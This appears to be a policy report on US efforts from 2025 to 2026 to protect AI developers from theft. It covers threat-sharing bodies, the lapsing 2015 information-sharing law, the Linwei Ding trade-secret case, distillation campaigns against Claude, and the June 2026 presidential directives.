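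The same act contains the yearly authorization for the intelligence agencies, which directs the NSA to produce AI security guidance through its AI Security Center. The guidance is to identify weak points in advanced AI systems and their supply chains, and ways to protect them from theft and sabotage. The provision resembles the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, the bill that Christopher Covino of IAPS had suggested in July. Developers don't have to follow the guidance, but their security staff could compare their defenses with specific advice based on what the NSA knows about real attackers.

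On January 14, 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, testified to a House Science subcommittee about the Action Plan. His office had led the writing of the plan and was overseeing its implementation. The Wilson Center reports that he summarized it as three priorities: removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance, and exporting American technology. Protecting AI companies from spies was not a separate priority. The House Science Committee charter summarizes the plan at some length, including its standards for high-security government data centers, but also omits the action on protecting AI companies. The committee has jurisdiction over CAISI, one of the agencies leading that action.

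The omission gave understaffed agencies little reason to put the company-protection action first. It doesn't mean the administration had dropped the idea, since a hearing on more than a hundred recommendations can't cover them all.

### Homeland Security and the planned AI-ISAC

By August 2025, AI developers could already report intrusions to CISA, Homeland Security's cyber agency, under a voluntary scheme that predated the plan. On January 14, 2025, CISA (2025) released a playbook for sharing information about threats to AI through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, in which government and private security teams work together. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Playbook to Boost AI Cybersecurity Collaboration*, CISA asked for reports of malicious activity against AI systems, suspicious behavior, incidents and vulnerabilities. Companies label what they send under the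 Traffic Light Protocol, which uses colors to show how widely recipients may share the information.

The planned AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC, would have given the field a permanent organization. In an established ISAC, companies in one industry support a staff of analysts. When a bank receives a new kind of fraudulent email, it sends the technical details to the center. The analysts check them, remove the bank's name if it wishes, and warn the other members, who can block the sender before the same email reaches them. Government agencies also contribute warnings and receive some in return.

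The plan assigned the AI-ISAC to Homeland Security. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the center would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry, and would probably help AI companies exchange threat information and brief the government. Its focus on a technology made it hard to decide who should be a member. Hospitals and power companies already had their own ISACs, while AI developers had the most information to share about attacks on models. Egan and colleagues recommended that the center include representatives of the AI industry.

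IT-ISAC, the technology companies' own center, welcomed the plan's interest in threat intelligence in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, but argued for using existing organizations rather than creating a new center. In October 2025, a private group launched an "AI-ISAC" at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida that was separate from the government's project, according to EIN Presswire's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025).

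On February 3, 2026, Nick Andersen, then CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity, gave the fullest public account of progress on the government's planned AI information-sharing center. In Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026), he describes a "pre-decisional memo" that was still moving through the government, with several options for the design. He had no launch date. The main question was how to divide leadership between government and industry. Andersen did not want the center to duplicate what private groups already did, but he also worried that companies might set up a parallel center if the official one suited them badly.

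More than six months after the plan, officials had not yet decided what kind of organization to create. No press coverage up to November 2026 reports that the center opened. The caution was reasonable, since companies won't send sensitive reports to a body they don't trust, but existing ISACs could have shared warnings about AI in the meantime without a new memo.

By then other bodies had taken over part of this role. In July 2026 the administration set up a group for AI developers and providers of essential services to share vulnerabilities that advanced AI had found, according to The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*. The Treasury Department's clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, is meant to get such flaws fixed quickly. It deals mainly with flaws in the software of banks, hospitals and power companies, but a developer worried about spies on its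 own network needs a different kind of warning.

It remained undecided which agency should protect AI companies. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) described an August proposal by the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation to make AI the country's seventeenth critical infrastructure sector, with CISA in charge. The sector would include model weights and the companies that train them. The designation would give companies access to federal services, many of them free, such as help after an attack and tailored threat intelligence. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, expected at least the most advanced models to be designated eventually, but predicted a turf war among agencies.

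The White House created a task force on AI in October 2026, but public discussion of it left out CISA, according to *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026). Experts told Geller that without CISA, the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators.

### The legal shield for sharing threat data

Companies need to know that sending reports won't create legal trouble, whichever body receives them. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 provides most of that assurance. Without it, a company that monitors its own network traffic to catch an intruder could face claims under wiretapping rules, and one that shares threat information with a competitor could face an antitrust claim. A company that reports an attack to the government might see its report released under freedom-of-information law or used against it by a regulator. The law removes or reduces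 each of these risks. In return, companies must strip out personal information unrelated to the threat.

The protection suits some routes to theft better than others. The law covers "cyber threat indicators", such as an attacker's address or the method used to get past a security control, and defensive measures. Indicators include methods of tricking an authorized user into helping, but a report that a foreign service had bribed an engineer would often contain none. The law's definition of a threat also excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer service's terms, so it is uncertain whether the law covers distillation.

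Congress originally gave the law ten years. It then let it expire twice and extended it for short periods.

| Date | Status of the 2015 law |
|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | Expired as a government shutdown began |
| November 2025 | Congress revived it until January 30, 2026 |
| January 30, 2026 | Expired again |
| February 2026 | Congress revived it until September 30, 2026 |
| September 3, 2026 | Trump signed an extension to December 11, 2026 |

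The first lapse came two months after the plan had recommended more sharing. Some companies said they would continue sharing, while others would not commit, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank (FDD 2026). Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cuts Imperil Private Sector Cybersecurity Cooperation* reported that budget and staff cuts had already reduced the government's contact with companies.

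In early 2025, Homeland Security also abolished its Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which had let several companies discuss threats together with officials. The council protected those discussions, while the 2015 law covers the technical data companies exchange. Its replacement, ANCHOR-CI, began more than a year later, at the end of June 2026, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026). Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* explains that the new charter omits the old council's liability protections. Executives therefore have less reason to speak openly than they did under the old council.

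The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) argues that Washington's enthusiasm for the 2015 law does not match how its sharing programs worked. The criticism is fair for the main government channel, an automated feed run by CISA. Homeland Security's inspector general found in 2024 that the number of threat indicators shared through the feed had fallen by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022. But the law also protects companies that warn each other directly, and there are few enough AI developers to do that by telephone, so the feed's poor performance is a weak argument against legal protection.

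Congress broadly supported keeping the law but could not agree on a long extension. The September stopgap passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to ExecutiveGov's *House OKs Stopgap Bill to Fund Government Through Dec. 11*. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that the main obstacle to a longer extension was Senator Rand Paul, the chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, who wanted changes to address free-speech concerns. The House put an extension through 2035 into its defense bill for fiscal year 2027. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that 35 business associations asked congressional leaders on November 1 to keep that extension, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version of the bill.

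On November 12, the White House task force discussed how to get infrastructure operators to report attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The 2015 law was due to expire 29 days later.

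## Insider cases and copied models, 2024 to May 2026

AI developers were reporting losses while agencies were still discussing how to pass warnings to them. Google caught an engineer copying its data-center designs, and xAI accused one of its engineers of taking files to a competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese laboratories of copying their models through customer accounts. The Google case is the best evidence of what an insider at an AI company can do, because prosecutors had to prove it to a jury.

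### Linwei Ding and Google's data centers

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019. He wrote software that made graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most companies use to train AI models, run efficiently in Google's data centers. His job gave him authorized access to confidential documents about the hardware, the software that manages it and the models that run on it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), for about a year starting in May 2022 he copied material from these documents into the Apple Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded those to a personal Google Cloud account.

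He took designs for the machines that train models, not the models themselves. The trade secrets covered Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Like the training methods that RAND studied, these designs would be useful only to someone who also had money, chips and engineers. In 2024, prosecutors alleged that he had taken more than 500 files. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*, from February 2025, put the number at more than 1,000. By the summer of 2026 the government's figure was 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*.

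Soon after the first uploads, a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered Ding a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 he was running his own Shanghai start-up, Zhisuan, which proposed to build software for training large models. In one document, the company wrote of Google's computing platform that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Ding did not tell Google about either company.

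To guard against this, Google logged transfers out of its network, limited sensitive documents to people whose jobs required them, and compared where employees logged in with where they used their badges. But Ding first copied material into notes, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Google noticed him only in December 2023, when he uploaded more files to a second personal account. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything.

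Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing. On December 29, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors there as Zhisuan's chief executive. It locked his laptop, reviewed his network activity and found the earlier uploads, 19 months after they began. Security footage showed another employee scanning Ding's badge at the office door while he was in China. The FBI carried out its first search on January 6, 2024, the day before his flight.

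Google detected the theft, and the government then secured the evidence. Google had the records that exposed Ding all along, but it did not look at them closely until it learned what he was doing outside work. That suggests an agency could have helped, since the FBI or an intelligence service might learn before the employer does that an engineer at an American AI company is pitching a start-up in Beijing.

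RAND's SL3 controls on copying would have protected design documents less well than they protect weights, because engineers need to read the documents, while few people need to read a file of numbers. A company could stop engineers from copying text into other programs, with some inconvenience, but a determined reader could still photograph the screen or take notes by hand.

### The verdict and its partial reversal

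Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft. In February 2025 they replaced these with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secret. Theft requires that the defendant meant to benefit someone other than the owner and knew that the owner would be harmed. Economic espionage requires that the defendant intended or knew that the act would benefit a foreign government or an entity it controls, and it carries a maximum sentence of 15 years per count, compared with 10 for theft.

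Ding asked for a dismissal, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored him. Judge Vince Chhabria refused because the espionage law doesn't require sponsorship, Courthouse News reported. At trial in January 2026, Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). Prosecutors relied partly on Ding's late 2023 application to a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai, which recruits skilled people from abroad. He wrote in the application that he planned to help China reach an international level of computing infrastructure. The jury convicted him on all 14 counts. An FBI official quoted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called it the first conviction on AI-related economic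 espionage charges.

On August 20, 2026, less than seven months after the verdict, Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts and upheld the seven theft counts, according to Reuters' *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. He objected that the government had told the jury the theft took place between May 2022 and April 2023, but its evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state entities came from the following autumn. Prosecutors replied that Ding had planned such a partnership from the start, but the judge thought no reasonable jury could have been sure of that.

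On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Prosecutors had asked for nearly six years and the defense for home confinement (Atkins, 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*). Chhabria's descriptions of the crime are hard to reconcile. In his August ruling he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*), but at sentencing he described a "systematic, brazen effort" (Mint, *500 secret AI files and a China startup*). The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing his conviction.

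On October 19, 2026, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the Chinese start-up program MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus under a 2023 law against the theft of American trade secrets. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the department accused Zhisuan of knowingly engaging in or benefiting from significant theft, an accusation that does not depend on a link to the Chinese government. Prosecutors say Ding agreed to give a MiraclePlus affiliate seven percent of Zhisuan in return for capital. MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

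The finding that Ding, a former Google engineer, stole trade secrets while building a business in China stands, subject to appeal. Whether he meant to serve the Chinese state is still in dispute. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* usefully distinguishes a commercial recipient in China from the Chinese government. That distinction matters in a criminal court, but it matters less to a company trying to keep its secrets, because Google's designs would have been just as exposed whoever Ding copied them for.

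### xAI's claims against a former engineer

In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in federal court in California. Li had worked on xAI's Grok models and had accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI alleged that he copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal system and tried to hide the transfer, and that he later admitted to taking files. xAI said it discovered the copying by reviewing its security logs. In September xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI staff to obtain xAI's secrets. OpenAI denied the accusation.

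These were civil claims, and a complaint gives only one side's account. Even if xAI proved all of them, the beneficiary would be an American competitor, not a foreign state. The Action Plan's phrase "insider threats" is broad enough to include such a case, but the agencies it names would have little to do. The company needs a court order to recover its files and stop their use, and it can seek one without the agencies' help.

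Both companies said they had found the copying through their own monitoring. That may be true of most cases that become public, because a company has to notice a loss before it can sue or call the FBI. An employee who passes on secrets only by talking leaves no log entry, so the lack of a proven state spy in these cases is weak evidence that there are none. Methods vary, and an October 2026 case at OpenAI involved a recording device.

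### How distillation works

Unlike Ding, who needed his access as a Google employee, a developer that copies a model by distillation needs only accounts with the company that offers it and never handles a confidential file.

Suppose the developer wants its own model, the student, to write better computer code. It first collects a very large number of programming tasks, many of which another model can write. It sends these to the stronger model, the teacher, and saves the answers, preferably with the intermediate steps. It then throws out the bad answers, which is easy with code because the developer can run each program and keep those that work.

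The developer then trains the student on the saved answers. A language model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next token and picking one. Training raises the probability the student gives to the tokens the teacher chose. After enough examples, the student tends to handle new tasks as the teacher would. The developer can also use the teacher as a grader. The student writes several answers to a question, the teacher scores them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely.

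A company that distills its own model can train the student on the probabilities the teacher gave to all the possible tokens. These carry more information than the chosen token alone because they show how close the alternatives came to being chosen. Outsiders usually see only the finished text. Some companies also hide or shorten their models' intermediate steps, partly to make the answers less useful for copying.

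Someone who steals a model's weights gets the model itself in one successful break-in. Distillation produces only an imitation of the teacher model, and the imitator still needs a reasonably good student model, chips and engineers. The student improves mostly on the subjects its developer asks the teacher about. When the teacher's owner releases a better model, the imitator has to start querying again.

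The teacher model's owner can watch for this and close accounts, but it can't refuse all questions, because it sells the model's answers. A campaign that spreads its requests over thousands of accounts and mixes them with ordinary ones can be hard to tell from many busy customers.

### The campaigns that developers disclosed in 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI accused the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek of distilling its models, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. Anthropic made a more detailed accusation on February 23 in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which said that campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had together held more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so the campaigns used proxy services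 that resell access.

VPN Central's summary of the accusation, *Anthropic Exposes Chinese AI Labs' Claude Distillation Attacks with 16M+ Exchanges*, gives 13 million exchanges for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and a little over 150,000 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek, the best known of the three in Washington, accounted for about one percent of the total. Moonshot's questions focused on software tool use and computer vision, and DeepSeek's on reasoning. MiniMax reportedly switched to new versions of Claude within 24 hours of their release.

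If the 16 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens each, which is only a guess, they would total 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek has said it used to train its V3 model. The copied answers therefore could not have replaced the main training of a large model. They could still have been valuable in the later stages, when developers use far fewer, carefully chosen examples, because a strong model's worked solutions are well suited to that.

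There are good reasons to be careful with these figures. Anthropic counted the exchanges from its own logs and attributed accounts to laboratories using clues such as internet addresses and payment patterns, and outsiders can't repeat that analysis without the logs. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused and has long supported tighter limits on China's access to AI chips. Its logs show what the accounts asked, but not what anyone did with the answers. Some of the traffic may have come from engineers at those companies who were only using Claude to write code. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation.

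Still, Anthropic is unlikely to have invented 24,000 accounts, and OpenAI made a similar complaint in the same month. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, both companies also told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that they had detected distillation from China. Large-scale querying probably took place, in breach of the companies' rules, but it is much less certain how much it improved the Chinese models.

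### The White House statement of April 2026

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, sent a memorandum titled "Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models" (NSTM-4) to the heads of federal departments and agencies on April 23, 2026. He wrote that the government had information indicating that foreign entities, "principally based in China", were conducting "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill leading American models. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, he also described the use of proxy accounts and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions).

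The commitments Kratsios made on behalf of the whole administration included information sharing, coordination on defense and work on best practices, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The administration would also look for ways to hold the foreign companies accountable. The offer of information was the most immediately useful part for the developers, because each can see only its own traffic. If one company learns that a block of internet addresses belongs to a proxy service and that information is shared, the others can check their logs for it.

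The offer also came closer than anything else in the plan's first ten months to the public-private cooperation the Action Plan recommended for protecting developers. But it dealt only with distillation, which the plan had not mentioned, and did nothing about insiders. The think tank IAPS was not satisfied with the offer and, in *AI Distillation Attacks*, called for specific accountability mechanisms and further policy on the link between distillation and access to advanced chips. A company that wants to train on copied answers still needs computing power, so export controls on chips limit what it can do with those answers. Trump included distillation in NSPM-11 in June.

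Kratsios warned that the copies could appear comparable to the originals on selected tests at a fraction of the cost, though he did not claim they were as good. He said this would undercut American companies, and that foreign developers could strip out the safeguards. Some coverage was less careful. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) described foreign entities as "cracking into" American networks, but distillation doesn't require a network intrusion.

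On April 22 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would require the government to assess such campaigns, publish a list of those responsible and allow sanctions against them.

A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai argued that, with the memorandum, Washington had turned a technical dispute into a new round of technology controls because it was uneasy about China's progress, especially its open models. The commentary was not an official response, but China's commerce ministry addressed the broader charge in October when it replied to the Ding sanctions. The ministry credited the country's AI progress to long-term research and investment and said this progress had "nothing to do with" stealing trade secrets.

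### Theft, breach of contract or competition?

American officials and Chinese critics disagreed partly about the facts and partly about what to call them. Kratsios accused foreign actors of trying to "steal American AI" (Ticong, 2026, *White House Says China-Linked Actors Tried to 'Steal American AI'*). If distillation is theft, the FBI can investigate it, the State Department can impose sanctions as it did in the Ding case, and helping companies defend themselves falls within the Action Plan's recommendation.

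The legal case for calling it theft is arguable but incomplete. A model's answers are not secret, since the company sells them to anyone who asks. Federal trade-secret law also allows reverse engineering, which means working out how a product functions by studying it. But it counts misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret, and fake accounts are a form of misrepresentation. The developers also have a helpful precedent in *Compulife Software v. Newman*, a 2020 federal appeals court decision. The defendants had used a program to collect millions of life-insurance quotes from a website. The court held that this could amount to stealing the secret database behind the quotes, even though anyone could look up a single quote for free. A developer could argue that its weights are like that database, but a defendant would answer that a student model reproduces some of the teacher's behavior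 and none of its weights.

Anthropic's own accusation fits a contract claim more easily. The company said the accounts violated its terms of service and regional restrictions. Such terms generally let customers keep the answers but forbid using them to train competing models. If that is all that happened, the normal remedies are to close the accounts and sue for damages, and the government has no more reason to intervene than in any other commercial dispute. A lawsuit is less useful in practice, however, because the defendants are in China, where an American judgment would be hard to enforce, and the false accounts make it hard to show who accepted the terms.

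The remaining possibility is that this is ordinary competition. Anthropic itself calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, and companies have long studied their rivals' products. Critics can also point out that leading developers trained their own models on vast amounts of other people's writing, often without asking. Fortune (2026) asked where illicit copying ends and standard practice begins. On this view, federal action would protect a few American companies from cheaper competitors, and a broad ban could also catch university researchers and small firms that train models on purchased answers.

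The reported conduct goes beyond ordinary competition because it used thousands of false accounts to get around restrictions that the sellers had openly set. It was less serious than Ding's, since no confidential file left the company. The public evidence supports "deception in breach of contract" better than "theft". The administration could share information about proxy services and suspicious accounts under either description. Sanctions need a firmer basis, because the government would be punishing foreign companies based on logs that only their American competitors hold.

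## The presidential directives of June 2026

Trump signed two directives on AI in the first week of June 2026. Executive Order 14409, of June 2, deals mostly with the damage that new AI models could do to other people's computers. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), of June 5, deals mostly with how the military and intelligence agencies should use AI. But one paragraph, section 4(c), gave agencies 120 days to set up partnerships that help companies protect their AI. This was Trump's first deadline for the protection of AI companies that the Action Plan had recommended in July 2025.

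### Executive Order 14409

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) aims, among other things, to "protect American ingenuity and intellectual property from exploitation and theft by adversaries". Few of its tasks serve that aim, and most instead protect government networks, hospitals, banks and utilities from attackers who use AI. Officials had 30 days, until July 2, to prioritize defending military and other national security systems. By the same date, CISA had to issue binding instructions to civilian agencies and help states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools.

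The Treasury Department's clearinghouse also protects others from AI. AI models have become good at finding software flaws. Without coordination, ten companies may scan the same program and send its maker ten reports of one flaw while nobody checks other programs. Trump told the Treasury Secretary to form the clearinghouse in voluntary collaboration with the AI industry and infrastructure operators. It was to divide up the scanning, confirm that reported flaws were real, decide which to fix first and coordinate the distribution of fixes. AI developers benefit only as users of ordinary software. For example, fixing a flaw in a file-transfer program closes one route to their model weights.

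Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until August 1, to design a voluntary framework for government access to new models. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies, and can give the government up to 30 days of access before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. The developer and officials can choose those partners together, giving the partners time to repair their systems before criminals get a similar model. Trump ruled out mandatory licensing under this section, so a developer can decline to take part, and officials can't use the framework to make better security a condition of release.

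Early access creates a risk for the developer, because more people can reach a valuable model before its release. The order therefore makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These are the order's only specific protections for companies, and they guard against leaks from the government. How much they matter depends on the form of access, which the order leaves open. Officials who send questions to a model on the company's servers never hold the weights, but if the NSA runs a copy on a classified network, the weights leave the company's control. The agency has lost secrets before, including a large number of classified documents that its contractor Edward Snowden took in 2013.

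Trump also told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. An AI company could be the victim in such a case, but this priority would not have covered Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, who had authorized access to the files he copied. The order lists laws on computer fraud, identity fraud and wire fraud, but not those on trade-secret theft or economic espionage.

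### What NSPM-11 replaced

NSPM-11 sets four policies for the "national security enterprise", meaning the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and other agencies that use national security systems. These agencies are to adopt AI faster, adapt commercial products to their needs, make sure those products are reliable and under government control, and hold commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use. The memorandum also covers autonomous weapons, procurement, a reserve of outside AI experts, and baseline security practices and testing methods for the government's own AI.

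The government contracts lawyers Ward & Berry argue in *Harden It or Ship It?* that the two directives give companies competing instructions, because the order stresses security and the memorandum stresses speed. That is a fair description of the overall emphasis, but the memorandum's instructions on protecting AI companies are more specific than the order's.

Trump's memorandum rescinded Biden's October 2024 memorandum, including its assignments to identify foreign threats to American AI. Under section 4(e), the nearest replacement, the Director of National Intelligence must prioritize foreign AI technologies, uses and policies that threaten the United States. That clearly covers a Chinese laboratory's progress but may not cover a foreign intelligence service's plan to recruit an engineer in San Francisco. Intelligence agencies could still investigate such a plan under their ordinary counterintelligence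 duties.

### Section 4(c) and its "willing" companies

Section 4(c) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires four officials to develop partnerships "with willing private-sector companies" to help secure the country's most advanced AI, including from malicious distillation. The officials are the Secretary of War, the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's director, who is to work through the agency's AI Security Center. They must consult the president's science adviser. Their deadline, counted as 120 days from June 5, is October 3, 2026.

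The memorandum requires agencies to form partnerships but does not require any particular kind of help. Trump wrote that partnerships "may include" six kinds, so an agency that offered only threat briefings would arguably have complied. The word "willing" leaves companies free to decline, as the Action Plan had done. Like most presidential directives, the memorandum depends on available funds and gives nobody a right to sue if agencies ignore it. It does not define which technologies or companies qualify, or set a level of security to reach.

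The list of responsible agencies changed considerably between the two documents.

| Agency or official | Action Plan, July 2025 | Section 4(c), June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Department of War (Defense) | Named | Named |
| NSA | Included through Defense | Named |
| Director of National Intelligence | Not named, but heads the Intelligence Community | Named |
| Energy Department | Not named | Named |
| Homeland Security | Named | Not named |
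| CAISI | Named | Not named |
| FBI | Not named, but belongs to the Intelligence Community | Not named |
| President's science adviser | Not named | Must be consulted |

Naming the NSA and the Energy Department brings in relevant expertise. The NSA studies foreign hackers, and the Energy Department's laboratories have protected nuclear secrets for decades while employing scientists who need to exchange ideas. An AI company's security problem is closer to the laboratories' than to a military base's.

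CAISI may be absent because Trump did not address the memorandum to its parent, the Commerce Department. Its absence is still a loss, because its staff already had agreements and working contacts with the developers. Homeland Security's omission is harder to explain, because the department is an addressee. Its cyber agency also has the most practice in helping private companies that do no military work. The plan's recommendation, which names both, still stands. The memorandum requires agencies to coordinate their dealings with companies only "when practicable" and puts nobody in charge.

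The memorandum is also addressed to the FBI. Government Executive (2026) reported that it calls on the FBI and other agencies to build "deep, proactive" relationships with AI companies. That phrase comes from the memorandum's policy on adoption, which aims to get new models to government staff quickly. Section 4(c), on protecting the companies, does not mention the FBI.

### The six forms of help

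The memorandum lists the forms of help but does not explain how they would work. Defense contractors already get versions of most of them, so those arrangements are the obvious precedents.

Contractors can get threat intelligence from the Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center. They report attacks to it and receive technical warnings based on one another's reports and on government sources. An AI company could receive an unclassified warning, such as a list of internet addresses that a hostile service uses, as soon as an agency was willing to send it. A classified warning requires cleared readers and usually a cleared facility. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance only after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That is more than four times the memorandum's deadline.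 With narrow exceptions, only US citizens can hold personal clearances. AI companies recruit researchers from all over the world, so the engineer who best understands a training system may be unable to read a classified warning about it.

In a red-team exercise, friendly specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. The memorandum's phrase "joint AI red-team exercises" could mean tests of a company's network, like those the government offers free to some contractors, or tests of a model's behavior, like those CAISI ran on ChatGPT Agent. A network test, the kind relevant to theft, would need the consent of the company and of any cloud provider that hosts its systems. AI companies store private conversations with millions of customers, and privacy law limits what they may disclose to the government, so testers would have to avoid that data or work on a copy of the network without it.

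Personnel vetting is the hardest to extend to AI companies. At a defense contractor, the government investigates anyone who needs classified information. Applicants list their foreign relatives, travel and debts, investigators check the answers, and officials decide whether to grant a clearance. Cleared staff must then report many kinds of foreign contact, and the government keeps checking them while they hold the clearance. This vetting applies only to people who need access to classified material, so the government ordinarily has no basis for investigating most people who train commercial models.

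A company can run its own checks within limits. Federal law requires an applicant's written permission before an outside firm compiles a background report. Government agencies hold more revealing records, but the Privacy Act generally stops them from giving an employer records about citizens and permanent residents without the person's consent. Civil rights law forbids most employers to discriminate by national origin. Immigration law also bars discrimination by citizenship status against citizens, refugees and many permanent residents, unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. A voluntary partnership may not meet that exception. A company therefore could not simply keep foreign-born engineers away from its model weights, and doing so would miss any American-born employee who sold secrets for money. Agencies could legally train a company's investigators,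 help it decide which jobs need the strictest checks, or vet employees who agree to it.

The memorandum limits joint security research to work "that the private sector cannot undertake alone". RAND's SL5 is the clearest example of such work. Federal laboratories often work with companies under cooperative research agreements, in which the laboratory provides staff and equipment but no money. The agreements can keep results confidential for up to five years. Competing developers that joined the same project would face antitrust questions, though a 1984 law reduces the penalties for research ventures that notify the government. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle, because most of a company's engineers could not use the results if an agency classified them. Even unclassified security technology may fall under export controls, and showing it to a foreign employee on a temporary visa can legally count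 as exporting it to that person's country.

A cloud company often owns the data center that holds a developer's weights, so agencies would have to work with owners, builders and equipment makers as well as the developer. Cleared contractors follow federal rules on guards, locks, alarms and visitors wherever they keep classified material, and government inspectors check their compliance, but those rules don't apply to commercial data centers. Agencies could check components for tampering, share construction standards or test whether a stranger can talk their way inside. The Energy Department, which protects nuclear weapons sites, has the most experience. Its work for AI companies would be separate from section 4(b), which orders a roadmap for the government's own advanced computing.

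Technical support like that for the Defense Industrial Base is probably the quickest to deliver, because the services already exist. The NSA gives qualifying contractors a free filter that stops their computers from connecting to known malicious addresses, and it scans their internet-facing systems for weak points. AI companies with defense contracts may already qualify, so the provision matters most for developers without one. Among other obligations, contractors must meet security requirements for sensitive military information and report intrusions within 72 hours, while Section 4(c) imposes no obligations in return. The difficulty for AI companies is mostly that a filter can record which addresses their computers look up, and customers in Europe or Asia may object to an American spy agency's involvement in a service that holds their data.

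### An approach to an engineer

Suppose an engineer at an AI company has access to its model weights. A consulting firm contacts her online and pays her well for a short report on industry trends, then asks for more specific information. Later her contact, who works for a foreign intelligence service, mentions that her parents still live in his country.

Before the memorandum, the FBI was the agency best placed to warn her or her employer. If the NSA had learned of the approach from intercepted messages abroad, it would probably have told the FBI. NSA reports normally conceal the names of Americans unless an official needs them. No rule required either agency to tell the company. The intelligence agencies' formal duty to warn covers threats of killing, serious injury and kidnapping, but not recruitment. Since June 2026 the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence have been instructed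 to build partnerships through which they could warn the company's security staff. If the FBI was already watching the recruiter, they would still want its agreement before doing so.

Vetting would have done little in either period. The company checked the engineer when it hired her, before the approach. She had no legal duty to report a suspicious foreign contact because she didn't hold a clearance. An agency could now help the company recheck people in sensitive jobs, with their consent, and might notice unexplained income.

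The FBI would investigate such a case whether it arose before or after June 2026. It could open a case before any file left the building, because attempted theft of trade secrets is also a crime. The company could examine the engineer's access logs. The NSA and the Energy Department don't investigate employees of private companies, so section 4(c) adds no new investigator.

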